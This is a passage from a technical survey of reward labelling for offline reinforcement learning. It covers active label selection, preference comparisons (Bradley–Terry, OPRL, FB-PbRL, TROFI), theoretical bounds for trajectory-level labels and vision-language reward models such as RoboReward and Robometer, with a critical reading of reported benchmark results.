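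A small percentage of a large log is still many labels. The medium maze log has two million steps, so SURE's 0.20% is about 4,000 labels, compared with about 45,000 for uniform sampling. The figures are about 6,000 and 115,000 on the large maze, and about 1,400 and 14,000 on HalfCheetah. Collecting 4,000 labels in batches of 64 also means running offline RL about 60 times, so SURE reduces human effort but requires more computation.

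The maze results are more convincing than the HalfCheetah results because Maze2D clearly needs a reward. On the same HalfCheetah data, AWR reached about 93% of its true-reward return with every reward set to zero. This may be why SURE's advantage over uniform sampling nearly disappears there when the target is lowered to 80% of the full-label return. SURE needed 0.30% of the labels to reach that target, and uniform sampling needed 0.36%. Training an IQL agent without any labels would show how much of that 80% came from the labels.

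SURE's advantage over uniform sampling doesn't depend on IQL. With CQL, SURE needed 0.16% of the labels to reach 90% of the full-label return on the medium maze, while uniform sampling needed 2.00%. With TD3+BC, which adds a cloning term to an ordinary value-based algorithm and doesn't meet the theory's conditions, SURE needed 0.14% and uniform sampling 1.92%.

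## Learning from preference comparisons

Many people find it easier to compare two recordings than to score a state or a step. Each comparison provides little information, so the learner has to combine many of them to estimate a reward for every step in the log.

### From comparisons to rewards

Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It treats each choice as a noisy judgement of which segment has the higher total reward. If $\hat R(\sigma)$ is the sum of the estimated rewards along a segment $\sigma$, the probability that the person prefers $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ is

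$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma_2)}}$$

If the sums are 3 and 2, this is $20.1/(20.1+7.4)$, or 0.73. Only the difference counts, so sums of 103 and 102 give the same answer. The training loss adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each choice:

$$L = -\sum_{(\sigma^+,\,\sigma^-)} \log P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-)$$

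where $\sigma^+$ is the segment that the person preferred. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the segment with the sum of 3, and 1.31 if they pick the other one.

Each update raises the reward of every step in the preferred segment and lowers the reward of every step in the other, by an amount proportional to $1-P$. All the steps in a segment are adjusted equally because the label doesn't show which of them led to the preference. The network can only learn which steps matter from many comparisons, as some states appear mostly in preferred segments and others mostly in rejected ones.

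The model assumes that people make more mistakes when two segments are nearly equal, and the size of the rewards reflects how consistent they are. Doubling every reward in the example gives sums of 6 and 4 and a probability of 0.88. A scripted teacher that never makes mistakes therefore causes a problem, since the loss can keep falling as the rewards grow without limit. One remedy is to cap the network's output. (Comparisons leave other properties of the reward undetermined as well, such as a constant added to every step when all segments have the same length.)

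### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Shin and colleagues call their method Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning (OPRL). It never needs to run a robot to produce something for the person to judge, because all the segments come from the log. On the mazes it works as follows:

1. Draw five random pairs of segments from the log and ask which segment in each pair is better.
2. Train seven reward networks on the answers, each from a different random start.
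3. Draw many more pairs and have every network predict the winner. If a share $p$ of the networks pick the first segment, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$.
4. Ask the person about the pair with the highest disagreement.
5. Add the answer to the training data, update the networks, and repeat steps 3 to 5.
6. Label every transition in the log with the learned reward and run offline RL.

A four-to-three split among the seven networks has a disagreement of 0.24, a six-to-one split has 0.12, and a unanimous vote has 0. If the networks already agree on the winner, training on the answer will probably change them little.

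Shin and colleagues also tried information gain, which takes the networks' confidence into account. Suppose there are two networks. If one gives the first segment a 51% chance of winning and the other gives it 49%, they predict different winners, but both with low confidence, so the expected information gain is close to zero. If they instead give it 95% and 5%, the expected information gain is about 0.71 bits. The disagreement score is the same in both cases.

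The table shows results with a scripted teacher and AWR, averaged over three seeds and scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the oracle agent scores 100. The column for the best trivial reward uses the zero-reward and average-reward returns from Shin and colleagues' test of D4RL, converted to the same scale.

| Dataset | Best trivial reward | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
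| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| maze2d-umaze | 12.8 | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| maze2d-medium | −11.5 | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| halfcheetah-random | 80.0 | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| flow-merge-random | −72.5 | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |

The small maze needed 10 comparisons and the medium maze 15. Randomly chosen comparisons were enough to produce most of the improvement over a trivial reward. Choosing them by disagreement instead added about 15 points on each maze.

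This second gain is much less certain. Shin and colleagues also report an average that gives less weight to the best and worst of the three seeds. By that measure, choosing pairs by disagreement still scores higher than choosing them at random on the small maze, 96.2 to 89.5, but the two are nearly equal on the medium maze, 91.4 to 90.6. The 15-point lead on the medium maze in the ordinary average probably came from one very bad run with random pairs. They say that disagreement beat random pairs on all five of their selected tasks, but their results show random pairs clearly ahead on flow-merge.

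The result also depends on the offline RL algorithm. With CQL instead of AWR, choosing pairs by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random on both mazes, scoring 54.8 against 87.0 on the first and 33.1 against 41.1 on the second. Choosing them by information gain scored higher than both, with 100.4 and 115.4.

The reward model's accuracy gives clearer evidence for active selection. On the medium maze, Shin and colleagues measured how often the model predicted the winner of pairs it hadn't trained on. Between the fifth and tenth rounds, accuracy rose from 65% to 78% when pairs were chosen by disagreement, but only from 65% to 69% when they were chosen at random. Better-chosen comparisons seem to improve the reward model, but this doesn't reliably improve the policy.

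The benefit of active selection also depends on how many random pairs it starts with. HalfCheetah's state has 17 numbers, compared with the maze's four, so Shin and colleagues started with 50 random pairs and added ten per round. Active selection's advantage over random selection shrank when they started with 25 or 100 pairs. They suggest that 25 pairs are too few for the networks' disagreement to be informative, and that 100 are enough to train a good reward model without further selection.

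### People and scripted teachers

Six people also labelled comparisons for the medium maze. The networks couldn't retrain fast enough between questions, so each person answered 100 random questions in advance, and the algorithm then selected 15 of those answers. Random selection gave an average return of 119.75, with results for individual people ranging from 116.3 to 123.2, compared with 134.6 for the oracle agent. Selection by disagreement gave slightly less, 117.25. When Shin and colleagues pooled all 600 answers and again selected 15, random selection gave 122.5 and disagreement gave 122.6.

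On the scale in the table above, 122.6 is a score of about 87, almost the same as the 86.4 from a scripted teacher. People were about as useful as the scripted teacher on this task, but the task was easy to judge because a viewer can easily see which of two balls ends up closer to a goal.

By contrast, the labels for a robot hand that turns a pen disagree with the true reward more often than they agree. Kim and colleagues collected these labels, 100 comparisons for each dataset, for Preference Transformer (2023), a reward model for preferences that depend on a segment's history and not just on a sum of separate rewards. Yang and colleagues checked them against the true reward and found that people had preferred the segment with the lower return in 60% of the pairs from pen-human and 55% from pen-cloned, compared with about 50% for random choices.

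Yet policies trained with these labels did well. Yang and colleagues' method, FB-PbRL, scored 70.2 on pen-human and 89.0 on pen-cloned. DPPO, which trains a policy on preferences without a reward model, scored 76.3 and 75.1. Yang and colleagues conclude that label noise is the main factor that limits their method on these tasks.

More likely, the labels hardly mattered. On simulated four-legged robots, where the data don't favour one task, Yang and colleagues added errors to a scripted teacher's answers, and every method performed worse as the noise approached 50%. The pen labels are at least that noisy as a guide to the true reward, so the good scores probably come from the recorded behaviour. Yang and colleagues also added a behaviour-cloning term to their algorithm for the pen tasks. Training the same method on shuffled labels would show how much the real ones contributed.

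Labellers may contradict the true reward because they prefer a smooth motion to a clumsy one that turns the pen slightly further, not because they are careless. If so, researchers should judge the final policies by asking the labellers which they prefer, not by the true reward.

Simulated mistakes don't capture this kind of bias. The usual simulated teacher changes a fixed share of its answers at random, and these mistakes tend to cancel out as the number of comparisons grows. A preference for smooth motion shifts many answers in the same direction, so more labels only make the learner more certain of the biased result.

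Scripted teachers can also detect differences that people can't. Yang and colleagues had theirs answer "equal" when two segments' returns differed by less than 5% of the average segment's return. They dropped this rule for the task where a point mass moves to a corner, because nearly every answer would have been "equal". On that task the teacher picked the better segment however small the difference, which few people could do from a video.

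Another set of human labels, from Choi and colleagues' work on LiRE, contains 200 comparisons of 25-step segments in which a robot arm presses a button. On this task, FB-PbRL succeeded 71.2% of the time and LiRE 70.0%, with a standard deviation of about nine points for each, so these results don't show which method is better. On the pen tasks, LiRE scored 4.5 and 14.4. Yang and colleagues attribute these low scores to LiRE's need for segments that appear in several comparisons.

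LiRE places segments in ranked lists, so if A beats B and B beats C, the learner also knows that A beats C. Sorting ten segments takes at most 25 comparisons if binary search places each new segment in the list, and the finished list provides 45 ordered pairs. The saving disappears if a fixed dataset compares each segment only once.

The pen and button labels lack a matching experiment in which a scripted teacher answered the same questions. Uni-RLHF (2024), a platform and benchmark suite by Yuan and colleagues for several kinds of human feedback, would be a natural place to run one.

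### Ranking whole trajectories

A person can also rank complete recordings, for example of different players in a video game. In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on such rankings, used it to label the whole log with rewards, and then ran TD3+BC. The reward model trains on random pieces of the ranked trajectories, and each piece gets the rank of the trajectory it came from. Some of these ranks are wrong, because a good player's worst moment may be worse than a poor player's best.

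In the TROFI experiments, a program ranked the trajectories by their true returns, with no human participants. TROFI's scores totaled 1,051.9 over 12 D4RL datasets and a 3D game, compared with 1,026.4 for TD3+BC with the true reward.

TROFI's total makes the comparison look too favourable. Sestini and colleagues tried ranking 5%, 10%, 50% and all of the trajectories, and the total uses whichever share had the best true score on each D4RL dataset, a choice that requires the true reward. With a single share for all 12 datasets, the totals are 963, 971, 987 and 960 respectively, compared with 992 for the agent trained on the true reward. TROFI therefore came close to that agent but didn't beat it. Ranking 5% of the trajectories worked about as well as ranking all of them, which is the more useful finding.

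Unlike most work on preferences, this study includes agents trained on trivial rewards. They did very badly, with total scores of 468.1 for a constant reward and 317.7 for random rewards between −1 and 1. Even on halfcheetah-expert, where expert data should make learning without a reward easiest, the constant-reward agent scored 10.9, compared with 105.2 for plain behavioral cloning.

TD3+BC itself may be the reason. It chooses the policy that maximises

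$$\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{2.5}{\text{average of } |Q|}$$

The second term keeps the policy close to the recorded action $a$. When rewards average zero, the values are close to zero, so $\lambda$ becomes very large and magnifies errors in the value function. The policy then follows those errors instead of the data. This happens with random rewards between −1 and 1 and with a constant reward of zero. A poor result with these rewards shows that the algorithm handles trivial rewards badly, and cloning is the better baseline here.

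The game provides little evidence either way. TROFI scored 34.5 there, the true reward 34.4, cloning 33.8 and the constant reward 33.1.

### Plus one and minus one

The simplest way to turn preferences into rewards, used in *Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), is to give every step in a preferred segment a reward of +1 and every step in a rejected segment a reward of −1. This needs no reward model, and any offline RL algorithm can then train on the labeled data.

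They prove that these labels fit the preferences as well as possible if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no state-action pair occurs twice. This is because the loss falls as the gap between the two sums widens, and if a step appears in only one segment, its reward can go all the way to −1 or 1. Exact repeats are rare in continuous tasks.

Individual labels can be badly wrong. If segments with returns of 10 and 9 form one pair and segments with returns of 2 and 1 form another, the segment with return 9 gets −1 and the segment with return 2 gets +1. Random pairing corrects this on average. A segment that is better than 90% of the others wins 90% of its comparisons, so its expected label is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The median segment has an expected label of 0. The value function is a network that gives similar steps similar values, so it can average over many such labels. It then learns roughly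 how each kind of behaviour ranks within the dataset, but not by how much one is better than another.

Xu and colleagues report that on D4RL this method often did about as well as training on the true rewards and usually better than other recent preference methods. That is encouraging for such a simple method, but many D4RL datasets also give good results with wrong rewards. The method can also use only the segments that someone has compared, whereas a reward model can label every transition in the log.

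### Training on preferences directly

Several methods train on preferences without a separate reward model. Hejna and Sadigh's Inverse Preference Learning uses the fact that a Q-function already implies a reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula lets the preferences train $Q$ itself. Contrastive Preference Learning replaces the sum of rewards with regret, which measures how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best ones. This makes sense when a person is judging decisions, since a segment can contain excellent moves in a hopeless position.

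DPPO adjusts the policy so that its actions match those in preferred segments more closely than those in rejected ones. OPPO learns a policy that takes as input a short vector describing a style of behaviour, then uses the preferences to find the best vector. Flow to Better trains a diffusion model on pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories to generate improved ones.

Dropping the reward model isn't enough to do well on difficult data. Yang and colleagues tested five earlier preference methods on exploratory recordings of a simulated two-legged walker, with 2,000 comparisons from a scripted teacher. All five methods had average returns between 232 and 254, whether or not they used a reward model.

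### Learning the dynamics before the task

FB-PbRL does much of its learning before it receives any preference data. It relies on the successor measure, which measures how often a policy will visit each state and action, with later visits discounted.

Suppose that an agent walks from A to B to C and then stays at C, and that the discount is 0.9. Starting from A, the discounted number of visits is 1 to A, 0.9 to B, and $0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 8.1$ to C. If only C has a reward of 1, the value of starting at A is 8.1. If only B does, the value is 0.9. Once the visits are known, the value under any reward is a weighted sum:

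$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} M(s,a;\,s',a')\, r(s',a')$$

where $M$ is the successor measure. Estimating $M$ needs no rewards, so a learner can do it on an unlabelled log.

A table with an entry for every pair of situations would be far too large. The forward-backward method of Touati and Ollivier (2021) instead approximates $M$ with two networks that each output a short list of numbers:

$$M(s,a;\,s',a') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')\;\rho(s',a')$$

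$F$ describes where the agent is heading from its current position, $B$ describes the place it might reach, and $\rho$ is how common that place is in the log. (Yang and colleagues leave out $\rho$ when they print this formula, but the next step requires it.) The vector $z$ represents the task. Substituting the approximation into the sum for $Q$ gives

$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z, \qquad z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[B(s,a)\,r(s,a)\big]$$

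The task vector $z$ is an average of $B$ over the log, weighted by reward. During pretraining, the learner trains one policy that accepts any $z$, using many vectors, half of them random and half taken from recorded states. When someone later supplies true rewards for a sample of transitions, the learner calculates $z$ from them and can use the policy immediately.

With preferences, there are no rewards to average, so Yang and colleagues search for $z$. Let $\bar B(\sigma)$ be the average of $B$ over the steps of a segment. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the outputs of $B$, and pretraining keeps those outputs roughly uncorrelated and on the same scale. The Bradley–Terry probability then becomes

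$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{e^{\,z^\top \bar B(\sigma^+)}}{e^{\,z^\top \bar B(\sigma^+)} + e^{\,z^\top \bar B(\sigma^-)}}$$

Gradient descent turns $z$ towards the preferred segments and away from the others. The search has only 100 unknowns for the walker and 50 for the four-legged robot, far fewer than the weights of a reward network. $z^\top B$ is in effect a linear reward model, built on features that the learner acquired without labels, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as having no reward model. The loss is convex when $z$ is unrestricted, so the search can't get stuck at a poor solution in that case. But their algorithm keeps $z$ at a fixed length, so the guarantee they claim doesn't apply.

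A vector found this way may be unlike any that the policy was trained on. The full method therefore then fine-tunes $F$, $B$ and the policy around the current $z$, while continuing to use the preferences to adjust $z$ and $B$. These are the average returns over four tasks for each type of robot, with 2,000 comparisons and five seeds. The maximum return is 1,000.

| Robot | OPRL | Pretraining, then a Bradley–Terry reward model | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, fine-tuned |
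| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah | 276.4 | 536.6 | 423.7 | 621.7 |
| Walker | 253.8 | 600.6 | 533.4 | 762.9 |
| Quadruped | 631.1 | 714.1 | 663.4 | 846.9 |
| Point mass | 337.5 | not reported | 69.1 | 570.8 |

(For the cheetah with search only, the paper prints an average of 344.7, but its four task scores average 423.7.)

The walker score of 762.9 is three times OPRL's 253.8, but the gap doesn't reflect only the quality of the recovered rewards. This version of OPRL trains its policy with IQL, and Yang and colleagues don't report how IQL scores on the same data with the true reward. If it also scored about 250, no improvement in the recovered reward would have helped OPRL. The five earlier methods have similar scores, which suggests that something other than their rewards limited them.

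The second column of results shows that pretraining followed by an ordinary reward model raised the walker's score from 253.8 to 600.6, which is most of the improvement. The rest comes from fitting the preferences through $B$ instead of a separate reward network.

FB-PbRL also compares well with methods that receive true rewards after pretraining. In this test, those methods used the rewards of 10,000 transitions, while FB-PbRL used 2,000 comparisons between 400 segments that together contained 10,000 transitions.

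| Robot | Forward-backward, true rewards | Best method with true rewards | FB-PbRL, preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah | 385.6 | 626.0 | 645.4 |
| Walker | 719.9 | 719.9 | 699.4 |
| Quadruped | 561.7 | 618.7 | 826.3 |
| Point mass | 398.5 | 671.1 | 501.1 |

The comparisons can't contain more information than the true rewards, because the scripted teacher calculated every comparison from those rewards. FB-PbRL most likely did better on the cheetah and the quadruped because it trained for another million steps on the specific task, while the other methods only calculated a task vector. A fair test would also fine-tune the forward-backward method with true rewards.

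FB-PbRL failed most clearly in the poorly covered bottom-right corner of the point-mass maze, where it scored 6.2 in the main comparison and OPRL scored 53.2. Yang and colleagues' error bound depends on how much the compared segments differ in every direction that $B$ can represent, and segments that never approach a corner provide no information about that corner. In the test with 25-step segments, many recordings were too short to show where the point mass was going. The search-only version did badly in all four corners, so fine-tuning was essential for this robot.

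The method needs few labels after pretraining. On the quadruped, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%. The main drawback is computing time, which totaled 68.5 hours for the four walker tasks, compared with 44 for OPRL. However, a single pretraining run can be reused for any number of later tasks on the same robot.

### When a label for a whole trajectory is enough

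Comparing or scoring complete trajectories takes less effort than labeling each step, but the learner must then infer which steps mattered. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how much extra data this requires.

They begin with $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, where each step has a hidden reward between 0 and 1 and each trajectory has one label, a noisy version of its total reward. Their algorithm fits a reward and a value function together. Among the candidates that agree with the labels and the data, it favours those that make the current policy look worst relative to the log, and it then improves the policy against them. This is pessimism about the reward as well as about unfamiliar actions. Without constants and logarithms, the policy falls short of the best one by at most

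$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

where $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some state and how often the log does.

They also construct problems on which no algorithm can do better. A learner may need about $H^4/\epsilon^2$ trajectories to come within $\epsilon$ of the best return. The known lower bound is about $H^3/\epsilon^2$ when every step has a reward label, so whole-trajectory labels add a factor of $H$. If a task becomes ten times as long and the developer still accepts a shortfall of 10% of the maximum return, the number of trajectories has to grow a hundredfold with whole-trajectory labels, but only tenfold with step labels. The extra factor is due entirely to the labels, because the hard problems have predictable transitions, two actions and good coverage.

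Preferences between whole trajectories give the same rate, multiplied by constants that depend on the Bradley–Terry model. Those constants may be large, because a comparison reveals little about the size of a difference in return when the outcome is nearly certain. If two returns differ by 10 on the model's scale, the better trajectory wins more than 99.99% of the time, and it would win almost as often if the difference were 12. Longer trajectories can have larger differences, so the constants may grow with $H$ as well.

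All of this assumes that the goal is a sum of rewards. Ren and Xie prove that learning can become practically impossible if a trajectory counts as a success only when every step is right. For example, suppose a lock has a row of 20 two-position switches, and the log contains random attempts to open it. Only about one attempt in a million succeeds, and all the failures have the same label. By Ren and Xie's formula, a learner would need at least 262,144 attempts to guarantee an expected success rate within 1/8 of the best. This is true even though the log has good coverage, with each switch in its correct position in about half of the attempts. If someone labelled each switch separately, a single attempt would be enough, since a wrong position reveals the right one.

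Comparing two failed attempts doesn't help if the person cares only about success, because both are equally bad. This is less of a problem if the person also gives credit for partial progress, or if the log comes from people who succeed fairly often. Short segments reduce the problem too, because each answer concerns fewer steps. But segments have to be long enough for the person to see what the agent is trying to do, and many of the 25-step segments in the point-mass maze were too short.

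## Labelling data with vision-language reward models

Given a description of a task, such as "put the bread in the oven", and images from a recording, a vision-language model can rate how well the robot did. The same model can label recordings of any task that someone can describe, so people don't have to compare hundreds of recordings or train a reward on demonstrations for each new task. The recordings have to include camera images, and the model can't detect things like how firmly a gripper holds a cup.

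### From a judgement to a reward for each step

The model's simplest output is a binary label for whether a frame satisfies the instruction. The step gets a reward of 1 if the frame does and 0 if it doesn't.

A progress estimate contains more information. Suppose a robot lifts a cup onto a shelf and drops it once on the way:

| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
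| Estimated progress | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Change from the previous frame | | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the reward is the change in progress, the step where the robot drops the cup gets −0.4 and the whole episode gets 1.0. If the reward is the progress itself, that step gets 0.2 and the episode gets 2.7. A robot could then get 60 by holding the cup still at 0.6 progress for 100 steps, far more than it would get by finishing the task and ending the episode. Rewarding the change in progress avoids this because holding still gets no reward.

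With a discount factor $\gamma$, the reward for a change in progress becomes $\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t$, where $p_t$ is the progress at step $t$. The intermediate terms cancel in the discounted sum, so an episode of $T$ steps has a return of $\gamma^T p_T - p_0$, which is higher when the policy completes more of the task and does so in fewer steps.

The drawback is noise, because progress rises by an average of only 0.01 per step in a 100-step task. If the estimates are typically off by 0.1, most of each measured change is error. Comparing frames further apart reduces the noise. For online robot learning, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) instead used the progress estimate itself as the reward and subtracted 1 at every step before success, so that hovering could never earn a positive reward.

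The third kind of output is a comparison of two frames. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of +1 if the current frame is closer to the goal than an earlier one, −1 if it is further away, and 0 if the model gives no valid answer. This reward preserves the direction of a change but not its size. If the model compared consecutive frames, a robot that repeatedly lifted a cup in ten steps and dropped it in one would collect a reward of 9 per cycle without making net progress. Comparisons between different episodes avoid this problem when they serve as preference labels for training a Bradley–Terry reward model.

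### Progress labels from the order of frames

Few robot recordings come with the progress labels needed to train progress models, so researchers usually derive labels from time. In a successful episode of $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the label $t/T$, so frame 30 of 100 gets 0.3. For comparisons between two frames, the later one is labelled as closer to the goal. This method needs no manual labelling and can be applied to any collection of successful recordings, but its labels are wrong in several common situations.

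- **Failures.** The last frame of a failed attempt would get a label of 1. Developers therefore leave failures out, and the model never learns what they look like.
- **Pauses.** If an operator holds still from frame 30 to frame 70, nearly identical images get labels from 0.3 to 0.7. A model that sees one frame at a time can do no better than to predict about 0.5 for all of them. One that also sees the earlier frames can learn that waiting is progress.
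- **Backtracking.** In the cup example, the six frames would get labels of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The drop would then count as progress of 0.2 instead of a loss of 0.4.
- **Late stops.** If the operator keeps recording after the task is done, frames that show the finished task get labels below 1. Liang and colleagues checked ten recordings from each data source to find where the task really ended.

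Liang and colleagues also measured how much training on time alone can mislead. On successful videos from robots and scenes outside the training data, their progress-only model's estimates correlated at 0.93 with the frame number, where elapsed time alone would give a correlation of 1. But when they used the model's final scores to rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, Kendall's tau with the true order was only 0.31.

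Their full model, Robometer, also learns from comparisons between videos, which don't require progress labels for failures. It learns to rank a success above a failure, a video that matches the instruction above one that doesn't, and a video played forwards above one that partly rewinds. Progress labels fall as a video rewinds. Training on comparisons raised tau to 0.54, and adding failed episodes raised it to 0.64. Rewinding doesn't fully resemble real failure, since a dropped cup doesn't retrace its path, but without the rewound videos the full model's tau was only 0.48.

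### RoboReward

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a dataset, a test set and two reward models that avoid frame-by-frame labels. The models score each episode as a whole, from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

Most of the episodes come from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot demonstrations that Lee and colleagues treated as successes and scored 5. The rest come from RoboArena, where people scored both successful and failed attempts by robot policies. To get more low-scoring examples, they used language models to write new instructions that a successful video satisfies only partly or not at all. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, is a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. The team also cut successful videos short. A vision-language model then rejected examples whose scores didn't fit the scoring rules.

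The training set has 45,072 examples. The test set has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, with task descriptions that don't occur in the training set. A person checked every test example and discarded those with unjustified scores, so the test set probably contains fewer ambiguous episodes than a real log.

Among 22 models, RoboReward 8B had the lowest error, with scores off by 0.665 points on average. GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.691, followed by GPT-5 at 0.811 and the smaller RoboReward 4B at 0.845. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, was off by 0.906. The weakest model was off by 1.607, while always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common. The general-purpose models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

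The averages hide large differences between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one subset and 1.366 on another. Gemini 3 Pro was the best model on a third subset, with an error of 0.395 against GPT-5's 1.174, but its error reached 1.491 elsewhere. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on a two-armed robot. A good overall rank is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on a particular robot, and anyone labelling a log should first check some scores by hand.

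Removing the artificial low-scoring examples from training raised RoboReward 4B's error from 0.845 to 1.450. Part of this difference may arise because the same procedure produced many of the test examples, so the training data resembled the test. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, removing the artificial examples made little difference (0.797 without them and 0.806 with them).

### Do better labels give better policies?

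Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a policy online in three simulated robomimic tasks, using rewards from several versions of a reward model, some trained for longer than others. The more accurate versions produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Learned progress scores also worked much better than a learned judgement of success or failure.

They then fine-tuned a policy on a real robot arm, with these success rates in per cent over 20 trials:

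| Source of rewards | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Person | 75 | 90 |

The order matches the models' accuracy on the test set, but the comparison covers only two models on two tasks. Other teams had less success with RoboReward. When Liang and colleagues used the 4B model to detect success while a robot learned to move a bowl, 45 of the 51 episodes it marked as successes were failures, often because the robot had moved the wrong object. A policy trained offline on data with labelling mistakes like these would learn to repeat failures.

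*Large Reward Models*, from March 2026, also addresses online learning. Wu and colleagues trained separate models for success, progress and frame comparison on 24 data sources: 20 robot datasets from Open X-Embodiment, two collections of first-person video of people handling objects, and two simulated benchmarks. They took eleven evenly spaced frames from each episode and labelled them by time.

The progress model's average error against those labels was 0.302. If the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven labels, always answering 0.5 would give a lower error of 0.27. Some of the model's error comes from the labels, because a single frame often doesn't show how much time has passed. The model was much better at ordering states in a simulator. On episodes from the starting policy, it correctly ranked pairs of states with different true progress about 80% of the time.

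Online training with progress rewards raised that policy's success rate in simulation from 55.6% to 58.9%, while the simulator's own reward raised it to 60.7%. Rewards from RoboReward 8B lowered it to 53.4%. These differences are small, and Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per reward, so another training run could change the ranking of the rewards.

### Offline RL on labelled logs

Few studies label a fixed dataset with a vision-language model and then run offline RL on it, and even fewer include both behavioural cloning and true rewards as baselines. The most informative comparison is by Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*. They had a vision-language model compare pairs of images from the dataset, trained a reward model on its answers, and ran IQL with the learned reward. They also trained IQL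 with the average reward at every step. The table gives success rates in per cent for two Meta-World tasks. CLIP is an older vision-language model, and its reward measures how well each image matches the task description.

| Task and data | True reward | Model's comparisons | Average reward | Cloning | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer, random | 99 | 91 | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Drawer, medium | 95 | 85 | 84 | 88 | 24 |
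| Drawer, expert | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Soccer, random | 30 | 23 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| Soccer, medium | 19 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 16 |
| Soccer, expert | 42 | 42 | 41 | 41 | 28 |

The reward clearly matters on the random data, where the model's comparisons recover most of its benefit. On the medium and expert data, the comparisons do no better than a constant reward or behavioural cloning.

The same team applied the method to a real robot that helps a person put on a garment. The vision-language model compared camera images, but the reward model learned from depth measurements of the same scenes. A reward model therefore doesn't have to use the same kind of input as the model that labels its data.

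Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, tested Meta-World data in which about half of the 2,500 episodes succeed. Gemini compared 10,000 pairs of segments for each task, using three frames from each segment. One method trained a reward model on the answers and ran IQL. The team's own method, PLARE, trained the policy directly on the answers with Contrastive Preference Learning. The last column shows the same algorithm with true preference labels. Success rates are in per cent:

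| Task | Cloning | Reward model and IQL | PLARE | True preference labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawer open | 61.5 | 67.4 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Sweep into | 49.3 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Plate slide | 39.1 | 49.0 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| Door open | 57.5 | 65.2 | 70.9 | 85.0 |

Both methods beat cloning on every task, even though between 19% and 31% of Gemini's labels were wrong. Better labels would help with sweeping and door opening, where PLARE does much worse than the same algorithm with true labels. It's harder to say why the reward model did worse than PLARE, because Luu and colleagues didn't run IQL with the true reward. They also didn't test cloning only the successful episodes, which would be a natural baseline here because half the data would remain.

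Liang and colleagues ran the closest test of a modern progress model, Robometer. They recorded 30 successes and 45 failures of a real robot arm putting bread in an oven, and a smaller mixed dataset for each of three tasks on a cluttered table. With Robometer's progress estimates as rewards, IQL succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as with the better of two alternatives, which were RoboReward's scores and a reward given only at the end of a successful episode.

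IQL did better with Robometer's rewards than with a success reward, but this doesn't show that Robometer identifies success more accurately. Its rewards arrive at every step, so IQL could use a discount of 0.9, which reduces a success reward 100 steps away to 0.00003 of its value. The comparison shows that frequent rewards helped IQL, but it includes no cloned policy, and cloning the 30 successful demonstrations might have done as well.

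*Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Luu and colleagues, 2025) also lacks a cloning baseline. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored every action from 0 to 10 for its contribution to the task, across 73,000 simulated household episodes. IQL did best when trained on these scores plus a reward of 1 at the end of each episode. When the agent started from a new position, performance fell by 39% with this combination and by 50% with the final reward alone. Cloning should be strong on this data, because every episode completes its instruction.

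Labels can also be useful without offline RL. Wu and colleagues collected 60 attempts per task from a real robot's starting policy and scored them with their progress model. They cloned the high-scoring attempts, giving the best ones more weight, cut some off soon after the point of highest progress and discarded the rest. For comparison, they scored the same attempts with Qwen3-VL, the general model from which they had built theirs. The table gives success rates in per cent over 60 trials:

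| Task | Starting policy | Scores from Qwen3-VL | Scores from the progress model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giraffe in bowl | 38.3 | 45.0 | 56.7 |
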